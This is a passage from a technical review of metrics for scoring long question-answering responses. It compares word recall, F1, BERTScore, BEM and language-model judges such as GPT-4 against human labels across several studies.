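| Llama-2 | 52.37 → 59.28 | 67.55 → 69.75 | 55.30 → 61.40 |

Llama-2 gained the most, and on Natural Questions it moved from two points below FiD to five points above. The scores for Flan-T5, which usually gives short answers, did not change. A general change to the data or the scoring program would probably have affected Flan-T5 too, so the length limit is the more likely cause.

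Llama-2's gain has two plausible explanations, and the paper tests neither. The shorter limit may have cut off responses before they reached the answer, in which case the model's score in the preprint was too low. Or the longer responses may have included more of the reference answer's words by chance, or mentioned the right answer in passing among several others, in which case its score in the journal version is too high. Both effects probably contributed. McGill-NLP has released the longer responses, so researchers could check how the reference answer appears in those that mention it only after the fiftieth token.

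More recent work supports recall over F1 when answers vary in length, at least for fairly short answers. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters about invented events, so the answers had to come from the documents supplied. They supplied one to five documents per question and scored 171,228 answers. As they added documents, the answers grew longer, and exact match and F1 drifted downward. Recall held steady or rose, and closely followed the verdicts of a model judge. The models whose answers lengthened most also had the largest fall in exact match.

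However, some of the judge's agreement with recall was inevitable, because the judge was instructed to accept an answer that includes the reference answer along with additional information, even in doubtful cases. A judge that follows this rule will agree with recall about most answers that contain the reference, whether or not a person would. Ross and colleagues also asked for the shortest correct answer and stopped each response at 64 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about responses of several hundred tokens. They report no correlation coefficient, and used the judge rather than recall for their main results.

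### Matching facts instead of words

Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, kept the idea of recall but applied it to facts. Their method measures the share of facts in a reference text that a response conveys, in three steps:

1. It splits the reference and the response into statements that make sense on their own.
2. For each reference fact, it finds the most similar statements in the response, first by wording and then by meaning.
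3. It asks a language model whether those statements, alone or together, entail the reference fact.

One of their example questions is which film directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The response calls Federico Fellini "Il Maestro", which a search for his name would miss. It also mentions Ingmar Bergman's son, whom a search for "Bergman" would wrongly count as the father. The third step is meant to catch both errors.

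Ardestani and colleagues compared their method with string matching on two datasets of list questions, QAMPARI and RoMQA, and on ExpertQA, which has paragraph-long answers. They scored each method by how well it identified which reference facts a response covered. The F1 scores below are for these decisions, not for the words in the answers. The harder cases are those where the methods tended to disagree.

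| Method and cases | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching, typical cases | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| LongRecall, typical cases | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| String matching, harder cases | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| LongRecall, harder cases | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

String matching does reasonably well on typical list questions, where the answers are names, and fails almost completely on paragraphs. These baselines are closer to strict recall than to token recall, the metric Adlakha and colleagues proposed, which gives partial credit for shared words. The table therefore does not show how far LongRecall would beat token recall. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplied the reference verdicts. It agreed well with the LongRecall authors' majority judgments on samples of 80 pairs from QAMPARI and ExpertQA, with a kappa of 0.87 and 0.82.

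LongRecall can measure whether a list is complete, which token recall cannot do when a dataset stores the items as alternatives. It still does not penalize false additions, because it only checks whether the response covers the reference facts. It takes 3.5 to 5 seconds per example and needs a language model to judge entailment, whereas token recall only counts words.

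## Language models as judges, compared with recall

Counting words takes little compute, but it cannot detect that "the emperor and his relatives" means the same as "the Imperial Family", so Adlakha and colleagues also tested scorers that use a language model to compare meanings. The table gives these scorers' correlations with the human labels, multiplied by 100, and repeats recall for comparison.

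| Scorer | Spearman | Kendall tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 20.9 | 17.1 |
| BERTScore F1 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| BERTScore recall | 38.8 | 31.9 |
| BEM | 53.7 | 43.9 |
| Recall (shared words) | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 judge | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Both coefficients favor yes-or-no scorers such as the judges, so GPT-3.5's 1.3-point lead over recall in Spearman correlation is too small to mean much. GPT-4's 7.4-point lead is more convincing, and it was the same size in the preprint.

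### BERTScore and BEM

Both of these scorers use BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. BERTScore turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, then matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. It averages the similarities to get softer versions of precision, recall and F1, so a synonym should earn some credit.

In practice, all three versions of BERTScore did worse than ordinary F1, which reached 47.3. In an example from the preprint where the reference answer is "yes, that is correct", the response "yes" gets a BERTScore of 0.806 and "no" gets 0.815. Adlakha et al. suspect that BERT's vectors are poor for very short texts, and most reference answers are very short. BERTScore also gives lower scores to full sentences, much as F1 does. On the labelled sample from Natural Questions, FiD's average BERTScore was 94.9% and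 GPT-3.5's was 84.6%, although people accepted more of GPT-3.5's responses.

BEM, short for "BERT matching", is a classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on human judgments of whether two answers to a question are equivalent. It handles some long responses well. For example, it gave Alpaca's sentence about the Ars Nova Theater 98.9%, where F1 gave 26%. But its training answers came from systems built for SQuAD, so few were long. On TopiOCQA, the GPT judges received the whole conversation, while BEM received only the latest question. It therefore had to assess answers to "does she donate to any charity?" without the earlier turns that identified "she".

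### What the judge prompt asks for

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no special training as judges. Each received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to reply "yes" or "no". The prompt has four main rules:

1. The response must contain all the information in the reference answer, including numbers and dates.
2. It must not contradict the reference answer.
3. It may contain extra information.
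4. If it states something as a possibility, the judge should treat that as a definite answer.

Together, the first and third rules describe recall of meaning instead of words, with no partial credit. The second rule adds a consistency check that recall lacks. "Ottawa is not the capital of Canada" should fail, and so should Alpaca's answer that *Pond Hockey* is the documentary about fiscal issues, although both contain the reference answer. The fourth rule makes it harder to gain credit by hedging. "It could be Ottawa or Toronto" would count as asserting both, so it should fail, although its recall would be 1.

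The prompt's first rule is stricter than the human annotators were, since they accepted partial lists of a singer's songs. A judge that followed the prompt exactly would reject those lists, so some of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the annotators may come from the prompt rather than a weakness in the model.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The published averages allow a rough reconstruction of the verdicts behind the correlation of 67.5. In this reconstruction, GPT-4 accepted about 89% of the 961 responses that people judged correct and about 13% of the 239 they judged incorrect.

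| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: correct | 855 | 31 |
| GPT-4: incorrect | 106 | 208 |

These counts were calculated from rounded percentages and are not published figures. They give a correlation of about 69, slightly above the reported 67.5, and rounding explains only part of the difference.

On these counts, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about 89% of the time and made about 137 errors. Marking every response correct would give 80% agreement and 239 errors. The kappa between GPT-4 and the annotators is about 0.68, compared with 0.76 between the annotators themselves. GPT-4 was much more reliable when it accepted a response than when it rejected one. About 3% of the responses it accepted were wrong, while about a third of those it rejected were right.

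GPT-4 also underestimates how often the models are right. It accepted about 74% of the responses, while people accepted 80%. Mean recall was about 73%, so GPT-4 was hardly better than recall for estimating overall accuracy.

In the preprint, Adlakha and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected 70 (24%) of the 296 correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less. Open-ended questions were the most common type among these rejections. GPT-4 had much less trouble with elaborate answers and complete lists, which cause most of F1's failures.

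One of the 70 was a response to the question about charity, where "she" is J.K. Rowling. The reference answer says yes, and adds that she wrote a foreword for an anthology that raised money for single-parent families. Alpaca also said yes, but mentioned instead that she had donated the proceeds of several books. The annotators accepted this. The prompt required GPT-4 to reject it because it left out the foreword. GPT-4 did not always apply the rule so literally. It accepted Flan-T5's description of the Watergate scandal, even though the description does not mention any illegal activities.

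### GPT-3.5's lead over FiD

A scorer can agree well with people on individual responses and still be biased toward one system. As the previous section explained, recall overstates GPT-3.5's lead over FiD on the preprint's labelled sample. GPT-4 overstates it more. Each cell gives the lead in percentage points.

| Dataset | People | Recall | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11 | 14 | 17 |
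| HotpotQA | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| TopiOCQA | 13 | 16 | 27 |

The lead on TopiOCQA doubles when GPT-4 is the judge. With 100 questions per dataset, the smaller discrepancies could be due to chance, but the 14-point one on TopiOCQA probably is not.

GPT-4 judged both systems more strictly than people did, especially FiD. On TopiOCQA it accepted 18 fewer of FiD's responses than people did, and only 4 fewer of GPT-3.5's. The prompt may explain this, because TopiOCQA has long reference answers and a brief response is more likely to omit a detail that the prompt requires. Flan-T5, which also tends to answer briefly, lost 17 points on TopiOCQA.

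GPT-4 may also have favored text from a closely related OpenAI model. Alpaca writes full sentences too, but it lost 11 points on TopiOCQA, so length alone does not explain the pattern. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

The ranking of the systems depended less on the evaluation method than the gaps between their scores did. GPT-4 ranked the four systems in the same order as people did on every dataset, except for a tie on HotpotQA. Recall's ranking differed from the human one only on TopiOCQA, where it reversed FiD and Flan-T5, which were about half a point apart.

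### A more pessimistic study

Kamalloo and colleagues studied model judges at about the same time and concluded that there was "no substitute for human evaluation". They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. Two of the authors judged the 1,490 distinct answers, and a third person settled disagreements. The human judges could use a search engine and did not know which answers were reference answers.

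Two of the systems were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model closely related to GPT-3.5. Both answered without retrieved passages. One was given 64 sample questions with answers, and the other was given none. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method accepted.

| Method | InstructGPT without examples | InstructGPT with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 33.9 |
| BEM | 63.5 | 59.5 |
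| InstructGPT judge | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 judge | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| People | 71.4 | 75.8 |

Exact match missed most of the correct answers, as it did for Adlakha and colleagues, while the model-based scorers accepted some wrong ones. People rated InstructGPT 4 points higher with examples than without, but the InstructGPT judge rated it 9 points higher without them. Without examples, InstructGPT wrote long answers and sometimes invented details. People rejected 86 of these answers, and 47 of those 86 contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

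The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Adlakha and colleagues gave their models the relevant passage, so the models were less likely to make up answers. Their judge prompt also set out rules, while Kamalloo and colleagues simply asked "Is candidate correct?". Much of the pessimism comes from the weaker judge's results, since GPT-4 made 9 mistakes, or 3% of the questions.

The two studies found similar rates of wrong rejection. GPT-4 rejected 137 (28%) of 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, compared with 24% of low-F1 responses in the other study.

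Kamalloo and colleagues also found two cases in which GPT-4 seemed to rely on its own memory over the reference answer. When the question was who sings "Somebody's Watching Me" with Michael Jackson, GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson", although this was one of the reference answers. Adlakha and colleagues suggest that a model's general knowledge helps it to judge, and it can help when a reference answer is incomplete. But when a judge overrides the reference, its verdicts no longer measure agreement with it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and current models may behave differently. Accepting exact matches automatically and sending only the remaining responses to the judge would be a simple precaution. It would add few errors, because exact match almost never accepts an incorrect response.

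### Are the reasons for preferring recall still good?

Adlakha and colleagues used recall for their main results, even though GPT-4 agreed better with people, because proprietary models cost money to use and there is evidence that model judges have systematic biases. In the preprint, they added that judges can be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Results from a proprietary model may also be hard to reproduce, because the company can change or withdraw it.

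Cost was a serious obstacle in 2023, because scoring five systems on all 13,529 questions takes about 68,000 judgments. Researchers can now run capable judges on their own machines, because many developers publish their models' weights. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three human annotators on 1,994 answers, scored as wrong, partly right or right. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.801. The best judge, the open-weight Mixtral-8x22B, reached 0.813 with the annotators, while GPT-4 reached 0.723. The newer GPT-5-chat did no better than GPT-4, at 0.720.

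Mixtral-8x22B also wrote some of the answers it judged, which may have helped it. Han and colleagues leave open whether a judge that agrees with people more than people agree with each other is more reliable or is ignoring real ambiguities.

Even very small judges can work. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) used four open-weight judges to score one model's responses to 9,045 questions in *ListQA*, a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, ranked the responses almost exactly as the default judge with 120 billion did (a Spearman correlation of 0.972), though the two could share the same errors. Small judges varied more in the tests by Han and colleagues, where one with 4 billion parameters reached a kappa of 0.749 and another with 7 billion only 0.532. Recall still takes far less compute than any of these judges, but compute no longer rules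 out a judge for a dataset of this size.

Open weights also largely resolve the concern about reproducibility, because anyone can keep the same model. The judge's scores can still vary between runs, whereas recall gives identical scores every time. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran scored three models' responses five times each with the same judge. Each model's average varied by at most 0.17 percentage points, but between 10% and 14% of individual responses got different scores across runs.

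Bias is the strongest remaining reason for caution. When comparing systems, the main danger is that the judge is stricter with one than with another, as GPT-4 was with FiD. This can happen even when average agreement is high. ListQA offers some reassurance, because people also graded responses from three models. The judge's average score, an F1 that counts list items instead of words, was lower than people's by 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.4 for a Qwen model, which slightly narrowed the gaps between the models. But all three models followed the same formatting instructions, so this does not test a comparison between brief and wordy systems.

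Using several judges may reduce the influence of any one model's preferences. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of questions about scientific papers, uses a majority vote of five judges from different developers. The vote matched human verdicts on 184 of 200 answers (92.0%, kappa 0.802), though with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 95%. The prompt also tells the judges to reject any answer that introduces "a substantive error", so it comes closer to testing the whole response than the prompt Adlakha and colleagues used.

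### Why figures from different datasets are hard to compare

The 92% from SciEGQA and GPT-4's 89% don't show that judges have improved by three points, because these figures depend on the answers as well as on the judge. Even if a judge always accepted 89% of correct answers and 13% of incorrect ones, as GPT-4 did, its results would change with the share of answers that are correct.

| Share of answers that are correct | Agreement | Kappa | Correlation |
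|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Agreement barely changes across the rows, although a judge that always said "correct" would reach 50% agreement in the first row and 95% in the last. The actual judge is equally good in every row, but kappa and the correlation fall sharply.

Studies also correlate different things. GPT-4's correlation of 67.5 is based on yes-or-no verdicts on single responses. Kamalloo and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.79 for GPT-4, but they compare rankings of 12 systems, where errors on individual answers can cancel out. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report 0.965 for scores averaged over the items in each list. Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too harsh. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a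 judge could still have a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. The human standard varies too, since some annotators see the reference answer and others search for evidence.

Comparing two scorers on the same human labels avoids most of these problems. Besides the original study, ListQA provides such a comparison for 3,313 list items. Its judge agreed with people on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.793. A simple rule, which accepted an item if its word-overlap score with the reference item was at least 0.5, agreed with people on 89.3%, with a kappa of 0.735. Word matching probably came this close because the items are mostly short names, dates and titles, which leave little room for paraphrase. The rule differs from token recall, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran applied it only after splitting each response into items, which removes much of the extra text that makes long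 responses hard to score.
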